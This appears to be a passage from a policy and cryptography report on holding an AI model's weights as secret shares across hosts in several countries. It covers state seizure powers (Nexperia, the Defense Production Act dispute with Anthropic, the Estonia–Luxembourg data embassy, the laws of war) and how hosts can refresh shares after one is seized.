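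The company remained split after the order was suspended. The court's measures stayed in place, and the Chinese side had begun looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had rebuilt its supply chain and was running the Dongguan plant again. Nexperia's Dutch company then sued Wingtech, its founder and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion, alleging they had built a competing supply chain (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

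On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber placed new restrictions on Wingtech and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

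Nexperia's Dongguan plant could buy wafers from another supplier, but hosts of weight shares would have nowhere to buy a replacement for a missing share. Only a side that already held k shares could carry on without the others.

### When one host state retaliates against another

Suppose the Netherlands takes control of the Dutch host, and China responds by forbidding the Chinese host to exchange messages with it. Both servers still work and can reach the other three hosts, in Brazil, India and Japan, but they can no longer take part in the same calculation.

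If the model needs all five servers, it halts. If it needs four, it can still run, but the other three hosts have to choose between the Dutch server and the Chinese one, and their own governments may well take an interest in that choice. If three are enough, as with Shamir shares and a stock of prepared triples, the other three hosts can run the model without either. A developer who fears retaliation should therefore plan for losing two hosts in a single dispute, which means setting m at n − 2 or lower.

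A high quorum could still deter governments from interfering. China's ban hurt European carmakers, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within weeks of the ban. If every host state can halt the model, each has some power to punish the others for interfering, so a government that relies on the service may leave the host in its territory alone. This only works on governments that care about the service, and it makes every dispute worse for customers. It also would not deter a government from secretly copying a share, because the others would not know to retaliate.

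Nexperia also shows that control of a parent company may not extend to its foreign subsidiaries. The Dutch court could appoint a director in Nijmegen, but the Chinese divisions operated independently, with government support. If one company runs three hosts through local subsidiaries and a state takes over the parent, staff abroad might likewise refuse to copy their weight shares. That protection disappears if headquarters can log in to the foreign servers, because an administrator there could copy a share in Brazil before anyone told the local staff to refuse. Each subsidiary should therefore hold its own passwords and give the parent none.

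### The threat to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such terms by 27 February. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers to direct private industry for national defence, if the company refused.

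Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Biden administration had already used the Act on AI once, invoking its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training and testing. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act, which lets the government compel companies to act. Title I contains three powers, and the arguments about applying each one to an AI model differ.

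Under a priority order, the government could have its prompts answered before those of Anthropic's other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. But a priority order would probably have left the two prohibitions in place, because the regulations normally let a company reject such an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

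The second power lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract. The main question is whether this power covers only products the company already sells. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can demand products a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. The regulations partly support Baker, since a company can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

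The government could answer that Claude without the two prohibitions is an existing product on different terms, with the same weights and abilities. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. The government's position would be much weaker if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards learned in training, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act counts developing a critical technology as a service. But courts might see forced retraining as compelled speech, though it is unsettled whether training a model counts as speech.

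The third power, the broadest, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used it in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein thinks this wording strengthens the government's side of the argument about contract terms. But the government has used the power so rarely since the 1950s that courts have hardly tested it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That would have been hard to show for Claude, since other leading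 AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least unclassified work.

### Why the government chose another measure

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. The threat to compel Anthropic had apparently been an alternative to this designation, not a first step towards it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that the threat and the designation are hard to reconcile, because within one week the government treated Claude as both essential and too dangerous to use.

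Legal difficulties probably helped lead the government to exclude Anthropic rather than use the Defense Production Act. To use the Act, it would have had to defend a novel reading of the law while relying on an unwilling company for military work. Excluding Anthropic required no cooperation, and the Pentagon could buy from competitors. As Endrias and Rozenshtein acknowledge, the government had a coherent concern that a supplier able to restrict how the military uses its product during an operation is a point of failure.

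The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted that keeping Claude in the department's systems presented a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

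A similar designation could leave a model with few or no hosts. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply Anthropic with computing power. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that the law does not allow so broad a ban. If a court upheld one, every host with a Pentagon contract would have to give up either the contract or its share of the model.

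The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it only to 11 December, in a temporary funding law (ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026)) that the president signed on 2 September. A pending House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. An expiry might not be permanent. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Act lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it.

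### Four orders to a host

A government with powers like these could give a host any of four orders. The table lists handing over a copy and handing over the machine separately because they have different effects.

| Order | Does the model halt? | Does it help a leak? | Would the other hosts notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running for us first | No, but other customers wait | No | Yes, because the order of the queue changes |
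| Stop running for others | Yes, for those customers, if fewer than m hosts will serve them | No | Yes, at once |
| Do not move or delete the share | Not at first | Yes, because an old share may survive a refresh | Perhaps not until they ask the host to move its share |
| Hand over a copy | No | Yes | No |
| Hand over the machine | Yes, if fewer than m hosts remain | Yes | Yes, but they may mistake it for a fault |

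If a government orders a host to **keep running the model but serve the government first**, the host cannot comply alone, because at least m servers have to work on the same prompt. It can only hold back everyone else's prompts until the other hosts agree to process the government's. Anthropic was easier to threaten because one American company controlled the whole model. If the weights had been split among five countries with a quorum of three, the Pentagon would have needed three willing hosts. However, the split would not have enforced Anthropic's two prohibitions. Hosts see only shares of a prompt and cannot tell whether it is a request for surveillance, so the developer would have to control who may send prompts.

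A government could order a host to **stop running the model for others**, for example by reserving its server for the army or turning away foreign customers. This order most resembles wartime rationing, and the closest American power is allocation. As with sanctions on a customer, the quorum determines how many hosts have to refuse before those customers lose the model. But this order comes from the host's own government, so the host cannot avoid it by moving the work to a foreign branch.

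A government could order a host not to move or delete its share. The order to Nexperia was similar, in that it mainly stopped the company from moving things. Such an order protects a factory, but it disables two defences for a weight share. The hosts can no longer move the share to a safer country, and this host can no longer erase its old shares after a refresh, which the hosts rely on everyone to do.

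Suppose three shares are enough to recover the weights, and a hostile government has already copied two. The hosts refresh their shares to make those copies useless, but if the frozen host keeps its old share as ordered, the government can take it later and recover the model from three matching old shares. The frozen host can send the correct messages during the refresh and still keep the old file, so the other hosts cannot check whether it has deleted the file. They could leave it out of the refresh, but then they would lose a server.

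The Defense Production Act originally gave the government an explicit power to requisition property, but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to a history of the Act by Nicastro (2024). To make a company hand over a weight share, American officials would have to rely on another law or make the very strained argument that the power to allocate "facilities" covers it. The Dutch Act might be more useful for obtaining a share because it allows temporary surrender for inspection. An inspector who has a disk for an afternoon can copy the weight share on it, so getting the disk back does not protect the owner in the way that getting back a machine tool would.

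Copying a share is also faster than going to court. If Anthropic had received a formal order, it would most likely have complied under protest, because the Act carries criminal penalties, and asked a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein notes that getting an order suspended can take only days. But PUMA's share of a small language model, about 110 gigabytes, takes 15 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A host that wants a real chance to object needs to make copying slow, or impossible without outside help, for example by encrypting its disk with a key that it does not hold alone.

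A government may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that a company can be brought to cooperate simply because the government has a power it could use. If a host copied its share after a private conversation with officials, the developer would have no order to challenge, and there would probably be no record for the other hosts to find.

### What the host would be paid

The conditions for using such powers and the compensation owed vary between countries. In France, Article L. 2215-1 of the local government code lets a prefect, the central government's local representative, requisition any goods or services in an emergency. The prefect must show that a threat to public order, health or safety requires it and that ordinary police powers are not enough. This covers many more situations than war or national defence. The state pays direct material costs, or the normal commercial price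 if the company usually sells the service.

That rule would compensate a host fairly for running the model, because hosting has a market price. It works badly for a copied share, because the host still has its share and has spent almost nothing, while the developer bears the loss. The developer may be in another country and may never learn of the copy.

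## Whether law can keep a host state out: Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg and the rules of war

A government can promise in advance not to use its powers against a particular server, as Luxembourg did for Estonia in 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online, and in 2007 cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites, as Nighat recounts in *Data embassies* (2026). It now keeps its land, population and business registers in a data centre in Betzdorf, Luxembourg, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Governments call such a centre a data embassy. Estonia could restore its records from there if it lost its own data centres or its territory.

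A developer looking for legal protection for weight shares held abroad would probably start from Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, the best-developed example of a state giving up power over foreign servers on its own soil. Estonia stores ordinary databases there rather than weight shares.

### What Luxembourg promised

The two prime ministers signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017. It exempts the room that holds Estonia's servers from "search, requisition, attachment or execution". In attachment, a court freezes property for a creditor, and in execution, it enforces a judgment against the property. Luxembourg officials may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative. Applied to a weight share, these terms would rule out orders to hand over the machine or a copy of its contents.

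The agreement presumes Estonia's approval for entry in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. This lets officials in to put out a fire but doesn't permit them to read disks. Someone who came in with the firefighters could still copy one. Encrypting the disk and keeping the key outside Luxembourg would help protect the share while the server was off. A running server holds the share in memory in usable form, so it would also have to wipe its memory whenever someone forced the door. Every false alarm would then take the server offline.

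Estonia's equipment has immunity from "every form of legal process", which would prevent a developer's creditors from seizing the machine through the courts. The data count as Estonian archives and, like the room, are exempt from search and requisition.

The terms on communications would matter just as much to a model that needs the server online, because a ban on seizure alone would still let a host state disconnect the server. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the centre's communications, and it must let Estonia use encryption. If a disaster interrupts communications, the centre gets the same priority as an embassy. Embassies mostly send messages, so that priority might not be enough for a large model's far heavier traffic.

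Luxembourg must also give the centre the same protection it gives itself. Its government told parliament in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) that the building's physical security would meet NATO standards. This protection helps against burglars and saboteurs, but it would help less in a country that cannot protect its own buildings, as happened when Iranian drones hit the Gulf in March 2026.

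Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. The hosts of a model could use that time to reshare the weights with a server elsewhere and make the old share useless. After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. This rule would keep a weight share from being handed to the wrong government if a foreign army occupied Estonia and two governments claimed to represent it. However, the share would probably stay offline until Luxembourg decided which one to recognise.

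### Where the protection stops

The agreement gives no immunity to people, as the Luxembourg government pointed out to parliament. Police are not allowed to enter the server room, but they can arrest the technician who looks after it. A developer should therefore make sure nobody in the host state has a password that opens the share.

Enforcement is slow. If Luxembourg broke the agreement and negotiations failed, Estonia could ask for arbitration. Each country then has two months to appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If the tribunal is still incomplete three months after the request, either country may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrators. An uncooperative host could therefore delay the tribunal for more than three months, and could have copied the share long before then.

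Luxembourg has a stronger reason to keep its word than the threat of arbitration. It wants other countries to trust it with their data, and it already hosts data centres for international organisations. Monaco signed a similar agreement with it in 2021. A raid on Estonia's servers would drive such customers away. The risk of losing them probably deters open seizure quite well, but not secret copying.

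The agreement covers equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores, so it would not protect a developer's own server in the same building. It may still protect a developer's share of the weights if the Estonian government stores that share on its own machine in Betzdorf. The agreement defines protected data by who stores them, regardless of who owns them, so the share would arguably become an Estonian archive.

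The developer would still have two problems. First, the agreement forbids uses incompatible with its purpose, hosting Estonian data and information systems. Keeping a spare share for the government might fit that purpose, but selling a chatbot's answers around the world would be hard to defend. Second, the home state would hold the share, and if it had such centres in k countries, it would have enough shares to recover the weights.

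### Bahrain and Saudi Arabia open the model to companies

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* covers private companies as well as governments. It applies to customers from countries that the Bahraini cabinet has listed, if they use a data centre that the cabinet has approved. The courts and authorities of the customer's own country have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. The decree defines content to include software, data and the results of calculations, so it would cover both a share of a model's weights and the intermediate results of inference.

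The decree may protect a developer against Bahrain but expose it to its home state. The home state's courts can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content, and Bahrain's authorities must enforce a final order if asked. A developer that rented servers in k countries with such laws would let its home state collect k shares directly from the hosts. It could avoid this by having an independent company from a different country rent each server. Each of those countries would then have legal power over one share.

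Bahrain's decree also has no clause against searching a building or requisitioning machines. A judge who followed it could not order a provider to disclose a share, but the army could still take the server and argue that it had left jurisdiction over the content unchanged. The cabinet can drop a country from its list by publishing a regulation, after which the protection lasts another 120 days. That should be long enough to move a share if the other hosts are ready to help.

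Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would create three kinds of foreign data hub. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explains that a private hub would serve only a foreign government, under an agreement between the two states. An extended hub would let an operator host data under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would serve ordinary customers under the law of their home country. The draft had not become law when CMS described it again in *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

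Staff at a private hub would have immunities like those of diplomats, which would fill a gap in the Luxembourg agreement. But the Saudi cabinet could end an agreement on national security grounds or if the two countries no longer had diplomatic relations, so a developer could lose its legal protection in the kind of crisis it was meant to cover.

| | Luxembourg agreement | Bahraini decree | Saudi draft, private hub |
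|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data does it cover? | Estonia's | Those of approved countries' governments and companies | A foreign government's |
| Does it forbid taking the machines? | Yes | No | Depends on the agreement between the states |
| Does it give staff immunity? | No | No | Yes |
| How can the host end it? | 24 months' notice | Cabinet regulation, then 120 days | Cabinet decision on national security or after a break in relations |

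In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* proposed common principles for such arrangements. They include the right to use end-to-end encryption without giving keys to an intermediary, a log of every request by the host state for access, and the ability to move to another provider. The paper also suggested guaranteeing the foreign user's access for a set time even if the host country's own demand surges. A developer could cite that guarantee when negotiating with a government that might want its own prompts answered first. But the framework is not binding, and the Forum designed it to support agreements between states, not to replace them.

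### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Nighat argues that data embassies risk giving governments only the appearance of control. Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia helped with Estonia's project, and Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A country with a strong treaty may still lose its service if a supplier withdraws. In Nighat's view, the arrangement fails if the treaty, the host's stability or the companies' goodwill fails. EU law also supported the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, but it would not support a similar one between India and the UAE.

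Defenders of the idea concede much of this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls dependence on private providers a core risk and accepts that nobody knows how well legal guarantees would hold up under economic coercion or in war. In addition to those guarantees, it recommends that a government with data abroad keep the encryption keys, rehearse for sanctions and armed conflict, and where possible spread its systems over several hosts and suppliers.

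Encryption protects stored backups well, because a host without the key has only unreadable files. It protects running systems less well, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them. Secret sharing avoids that problem, but it doesn't help if a supplier withdraws. A treaty between a home state and its hosts also can't stop the US government from restricting the American chips that all the servers may depend on.

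### Embassy archives in wartime

Real embassies keep their legal protection during a war. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) makes an embassy's archives inviolable at any time and wherever they are. Under Article 45, a host state that breaks off relations must still respect and protect the embassy's premises, property and archives, even in an armed conflict. The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) applies the same principle to computer data, and concludes in *Scenario 02* that a state's diplomatic data on hacked servers are protected regardless of where its missions are.

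Estonia's centre does not get this protection automatically. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the centre is not an embassy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The agreement borrows heavily from the Convention but has no equivalent of Article 45 and does not mention armed conflict. In a war, Estonia would have to argue that Luxembourg's ordinary promises still held. The two countries are NATO allies and unlikely to fight each other, but a developer copying the agreement for use with less friendly countries should add a wartime clause.

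Putting the server in an actual embassy would not solve the problem, because the Convention forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with diplomatic work. A government might have a better case for keeping a spare share of its own model on a drive in the embassy safe.

Even diplomatic data can lose their protection if they leak. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, believe that data stop being inviolable once somebody makes them public, though others disagree. On the majority's view, if hackers posted an embassy's spare share online, diplomatic law would not stop any state from saving a copy.

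### When the host is at war with the home state

A host state at war with the developer's home state can use its own laws on enemy property. The Hague Regulations of 1907, a treaty on land warfare, forbid an occupying army to confiscate private property, but that rule applies to foreign territory under the army's control, not to enemy-owned property in the army's own country. During the First World War, the United States seized large amounts of enemy-owned property within its borders.

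When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, German companies owned thousands of American patents on dyes, drugs and other chemicals. In October, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which created an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property. The act also let the president license American companies to use German patents. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation* (1931) explains, the American licensees paid their fees into the Treasury, which held the money in trust for the German owners, who could still hope to get something back after the war.

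In March 1918, Congress gave the Custodian the power to sell enemy property as if it were the Custodian's own. The Custodian seized about 4,500 patents, along with many copyrights and trademarks, and sold them privately to the Chemical Foundation for roughly a quarter of a million dollars. The American dye and chemical industry had set up the Foundation to license the patents to domestic manufacturers. Francis Garvan, the Custodian, was also the Foundation's president. According to the district court's opinion in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.*, the sales took place in 1919, 1920 and 1921. Fighting had stopped in November 1918, but Congress did not declare the war with Germany over until July 1921.

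A later administration sued to undo the sales. According to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925), the government alleged that the industry had conspired to get a monopoly and that the Custodian had exceeded the powers of the office. It also argued that selling the patents amounted to confiscation, which only Congress could order. The government lost at every level. The U.S. Supreme Court (1926) held that Congress could take enemy property in wartime without compensating the owners, and that the 1918 amendment had authorised the sales. It also held that the president could approve a private sale at a low price because the sale was meant to strengthen American industry rather than raise money.

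The case should worry a developer whose share is in a hostile country, even if the government at first only freezes the share. In under six months, Congress went from safeguarding German property to allowing its sale. A lawsuit did not help either, even though the American government brought it.

A weight share is still harder to exploit than a patent. A government that seizes a patent can license its own manufacturers to use an invention that the patent already describes in public, but a single share gives them nothing they can use. The danger grows if several host states are on the same side, as Britain and France were when they also seized German property in the First World War. If three of five hosts allied against the home state, each could confiscate its share under its own law, and with k = 3 they could then recover the weights together.

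The United States no longer needs a declared war to confiscate foreign property. Congress amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in October 2001 to let the president confiscate it when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The property must be under American jurisdiction, and the president must determine that its foreign owner planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Confiscation transfers ownership, whereas ordinary sanctions under the Act only freeze property. If the owner sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the owner.

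President George W. Bush used the power on 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. Executive Order 13290 confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money frozen in American banks, to pay for rebuilding Iraq. It exempted Iraq's diplomatic and consular property, which suggests that diplomatic status can protect property even when a government is taking almost everything else. The power would be harder to use against a private AI developer than against an enemy government, because the president would have to find that the developer had aided the hostilities. That would not be difficult if the developer's model had helped its home state's army choose targets.

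### A neutral host

A host that stays out of the war should be safer. In CCDCOE's *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), Blank and Jensen write that a warring state would probably violate neutrality if it used, damaged or destroyed a neutral country's data. Unlike the rules on seizing property, this protection would not depend on whether data count as property.

Neutrality also puts duties on the host state. Blank and Jensen cite the Tallinn Manual for the view that a neutral country breaches neutrality if it lets a warring state use its cyber infrastructure. If the model helped its home state's army, the enemy could demand that every neutral host disconnect, and the model would halt if too many complied.

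The hosts could reply that treaties from 1907 treat private companies more leniently than states. A neutral state need not stop companies from carrying telegrams for a warring army or exporting weapons to it, provided that any restrictions it imposes apply equally to both sides. The state itself must not supply war material. In another chapter of the CCDCOE book, Van De Velde considers whether data services resemble telecommunications or munitions. For a private host, either comparison supports leaving the server on. The case is weaker for a server that the neutral government runs, because letting it help an army could look like supplying a weapon.

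### An occupying army

Luxembourg's promises to Estonia would not directly bind an army that invaded Luxembourg, as Germany's did in both world wars. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations would require the occupier to respect the laws in force there "unless absolutely prevented". Estonia could argue that these include the law approving Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia, but the occupier could easily claim that military needs prevented it from complying.

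Other articles of the Regulations deal with property more directly:

- Article 46 says that an occupier must respect private property and cannot confiscate it.
- Article 52 lets it requisition goods and services for the needs of its army, in proportion to the country's resources. It must pay in cash or give a receipt and pay as soon as possible.
- Article 53 lets it take the enemy state's movable property if this is useful for military operations. It may also seize private equipment for transmitting news or transporting people and goods, but must return the equipment and settle compensation when peace comes.

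A server that runs a model on weight shares constantly exchanges messages, so an occupier could call it equipment for transmitting news. The host could answer that the server's purpose is to calculate, and that the occupier must therefore requisition it and pay promptly. Either way, the occupier could take the server if its army had a real need for it. Article 54 protects the connection somewhat better, because an occupier may seize or destroy an undersea cable to a neutral country only when absolutely necessary.

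The rules of war protect the weights stored on a disk less than the disk itself. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded that servers are property but data, strictly speaking, are not. Under that view, an army could copy a company's share of the weights and ordinarily owe the company no compensation. A minority of the experts disagreed, and Blank and Jensen think the law may be moving towards the minority's view. New Zealand's Supreme Court, for example, has held that digital files are property because people can identify, value and transfer them.

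Even if data are property, the rules protect them least against copying, which may not count as seizure. Changing the password would clearly be seizure, since the owner loses access, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so on a strict reading the owner has lost nothing. Blank and Jensen suggest a broader reading based on the law's aim of sparing civilians from the effects of war, but states have not agreed on one.

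In a war between states, an army may also capture war booty and keep it without paying. Booty includes the enemy government's movable property and any private property that has a direct military use. Blank and Jensen give the example of soldiers who hack an enemy defence contractor and copy its trade secrets. Selling the secrets for personal profit would be pillage, a war crime, but using them to develop weapons for their own state would be lawful. A model that can break into computer networks would easily meet the test of military use. The developer could argue that one share has no military use by itself, but not once the army has k − 1 matching shares from other hosts.

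## What a state gains from one seized share, and how the other hosts can respond

A state that has seized one weight share needs k − 1 matching shares from other hosts to recover the weights. The remaining hosts can change their shares so that the stolen one no longer matches. This protects the weights if the hosts finish before the state has k shares and completely erase their old shares.

### What is on the seized machine

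The share takes up most of the disk and reveals nothing about the weights on its own, but the state can read the other files. The program shows the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, which a rival developer would like to know. The state may also learn from logs when prompts arrived and how long they were. It can use the cryptographic keys stored on the machine to pose as the host.

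A seized share does not expire, because the weights stay the same for as long as the developer keeps that version of the model. With k = 3, a state that seizes one share needs only two more, even if it obtains them five years later. The share loses value only as newer models overtake this one.

If the hosts keep their used triples and message logs, a state can recover the weights without k weight shares. In the earlier example of a secret multiplication, the servers hid the weight 7 by subtracting a random number, 20, and they all saw the result, 88. Anyone who has a record of the 88 and later collects enough shares of the 20 to reconstruct it can add the two numbers to get 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each host should therefore erase a triple as soon as it has used it. Unused triples reveal nothing yet, but the state now has one share of each, so the hosts should re-randomise or replace them.

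### Refreshing the shares

The standard defence dates from 1995, when *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, showed how servers can renew their shares without assembling the secret. Suppose A, B and C hold the shares 52, 97 and 41, which are the remainders when 7 + 45x is divided by 101 for x = 1, 2 and 3.

1. Each server draws a random line that passes through zero at x = 0. Say A draws 10x, B draws 33x and C draws 70x.
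2. Each server sends every other server the height of its line at that server's position. A sends 20 to B and 30 to C.
3. Each server adds the heights it received, and its own, to its share. The three lines add up to 113x, or 12x after subtracting 101, so the new shares are 64, 20 and 77.
4. Each server erases its old share and all the numbers it used in the refresh.

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 57x, so any two of them still give 7. But combining A's old share of 52 with B's new share of 20 gives 84 instead of 7. For a larger t, the servers use curves of degree t instead of lines.

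A thief now has to collect k shares between one refresh and the next. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret must last five years, and weekly refreshes cut the time for stealing enough shares from five years to one week. A server that the thief controls during a refresh counts as compromised in the weeks before and after it, because the thief sees both the old share and the new one.

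The other hosts must leave a seized server out of the refresh, or the state will receive a new share. The state may try to take part using the server's private key. In the 1995 scheme, every server regularly replaces its key and signs the new one with the old one. If an intruder announces a false new key, the real server announces its own, and the conflict exposes the theft. After a seizure, there may be no real server left to announce a conflicting key, so the other hosts have to reject the old key themselves.

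A hostile host could also sabotage a refresh by drawing a line that misses zero, which would change the weights. To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues have each server publish values that let the others check its line without seeing it. If a check fails and the accused server's host cannot refute it, the others ignore that line. The scheme withstands up to t hostile servers if t is less than half of n. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme that keeps the secret even if most of the servers spy, as long as those servers follow the protocol. Fewer than half of the servers can cheat, however, and the traffic grows with the fourth power of the number of servers.

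The security proof for this kind of refresh assumes an opponent with limited computing power. In *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) found two attacks that work when the opponent has no such limit. A refresh may therefore be less secure than the original shares, which withstand unlimited computing power.

### When a state takes one of three servers

In the earlier PUMA example, the weight 7 was split into x₁ = 58, x₂ = 83 and x₃ = 68. Server A holds x₁ and x₂, B holds x₂ and x₃, and C holds x₃ and x₁. A state that seizes A therefore lacks only x₃.

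B and C can respond by agreeing on a random number r, say 25. B adds r to its two pieces, which gives x₂ + x₃ + r = 176, or 75 after subtracting 101. C computes x₁ − r = 33. Both erase everything else. Their new shares sum to 108, or 7 after subtracting 101, so they can continue as a pair.

If the state later seizes C, it finds 33. It already has the 58, so it can work out that r is 25, but it still lacks x₃. If it seizes B instead, it finds 75. It subtracts the 83 it took from A and adds 101 to get 93, which is x₃ + r. Without r, x₃ could be any number from 0 to 100.

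The defence fails if either host kept its old pieces, because both B and C used to hold the missing 68. It also fails if B kept r, because the state can then subtract 25 from 93 to get 68. C's copy of r gives the state nothing new, since the state could calculate r from C's share. Both hosts should still erase r, because they cannot know which of them the state will seize next.

### Bringing in a replacement host

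B and C now have no spare server. To add a host D, they can reshare the weight. B treats its 75 as the start of a new line, say 75 + 10x, and C does the same with 33 + 60x. They send D the heights at x = 3, which are 4 and 11, and D adds them to get 15. B and C also swap heights and add them, which gives B 77 and C 46. All three shares lie on the line 7 + 70x, and no host has seen the weight, 7.

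*Pivot* (2026) describes the general method, which can also change the number of servers and the threshold. Each old server must prove that it passed on its real share. Otherwise it could hand out consistent shares of some other number, which would change the secret.

A handoff also gives thieves more servers to attack, because the old and new groups are active at the same time. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example in which any three shares reveal the secret. A thief who controls only two servers in each group still ends up with three shares.

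*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves this by temporarily doubling the privacy threshold. In the example, four shares reveal nothing during the handoff, and the threshold drops back to two afterwards. The old group must then delete its shares. With about 100 servers spread over North America, Asia and Europe, a handoff took 4.54 seconds, and the servers exchanged about 2.3 megabytes. Oasis' *0023 keymanager secret sharing* adapts the protocol for managing a computer network's keys. It postpones adding a way to identify who sent a corrupted share, because doing so takes so much computing. A host under orders to disrupt handoffs might therefore escape blame.

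These measurements are for a single 32-byte secret, such as a cryptographic key. Maram and colleagues' formula gives about 7 kilobytes per secret for a handoff among five servers. A trillion weights would need about 7 petabytes if each weight were a separate secret.

Handling secrets in batches takes less work per secret. *Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues) describes a protocol that works even when messages can take any length of time to arrive. In a group of four servers, a server needed 13.28 seconds on one laptop core to receive 1,000 shares and pass them on to a new group. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 420 years on one core, or a day and a half on 100,000 cores. A version that allows a higher privacy threshold took 3,173 seconds per 1,000 shares. Both are research prototypes written mostly in Python, so a production version could be much faster.

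*DMM* (2024) reduces resharing traffic by packing several secrets into each share, so the traffic per secret does not grow with the size of the group. However, Zhang and colleagues explain that each extra secret placed on a curve of the same degree lowers the privacy threshold by one.

A developer that has kept a complete copy of the weights can split that copy into new shares, even if too few hosts are left to reshare. Its home state can prevent this by ordering the developer not to help.

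### How long it takes to move a trillion weights

If a model has a trillion weights and each share of a weight takes up eight bytes, one host's share is eight terabytes, or 16 in a system like PUMA, where each host holds two pieces. Sending eight terabytes takes about 1.8 hours at 10 gigabits a second and about 11 minutes at 100.

The table assumes that there are five Shamir hosts with k = 3 and that a state has seized one of them. The last row uses Yurek and colleagues' estimate of their protocol's data volume, about 2.9 kilobytes per secret, including checks against cheating. The other rows leave out such checks.

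| Task | Data per host | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one share to another machine | 8 terabytes | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| Refresh, with each of four hosts drawing its own random curves | 24 terabytes sent | 5.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| Refresh from a common seed | Less than a kilobyte | Under a second | Under a second |
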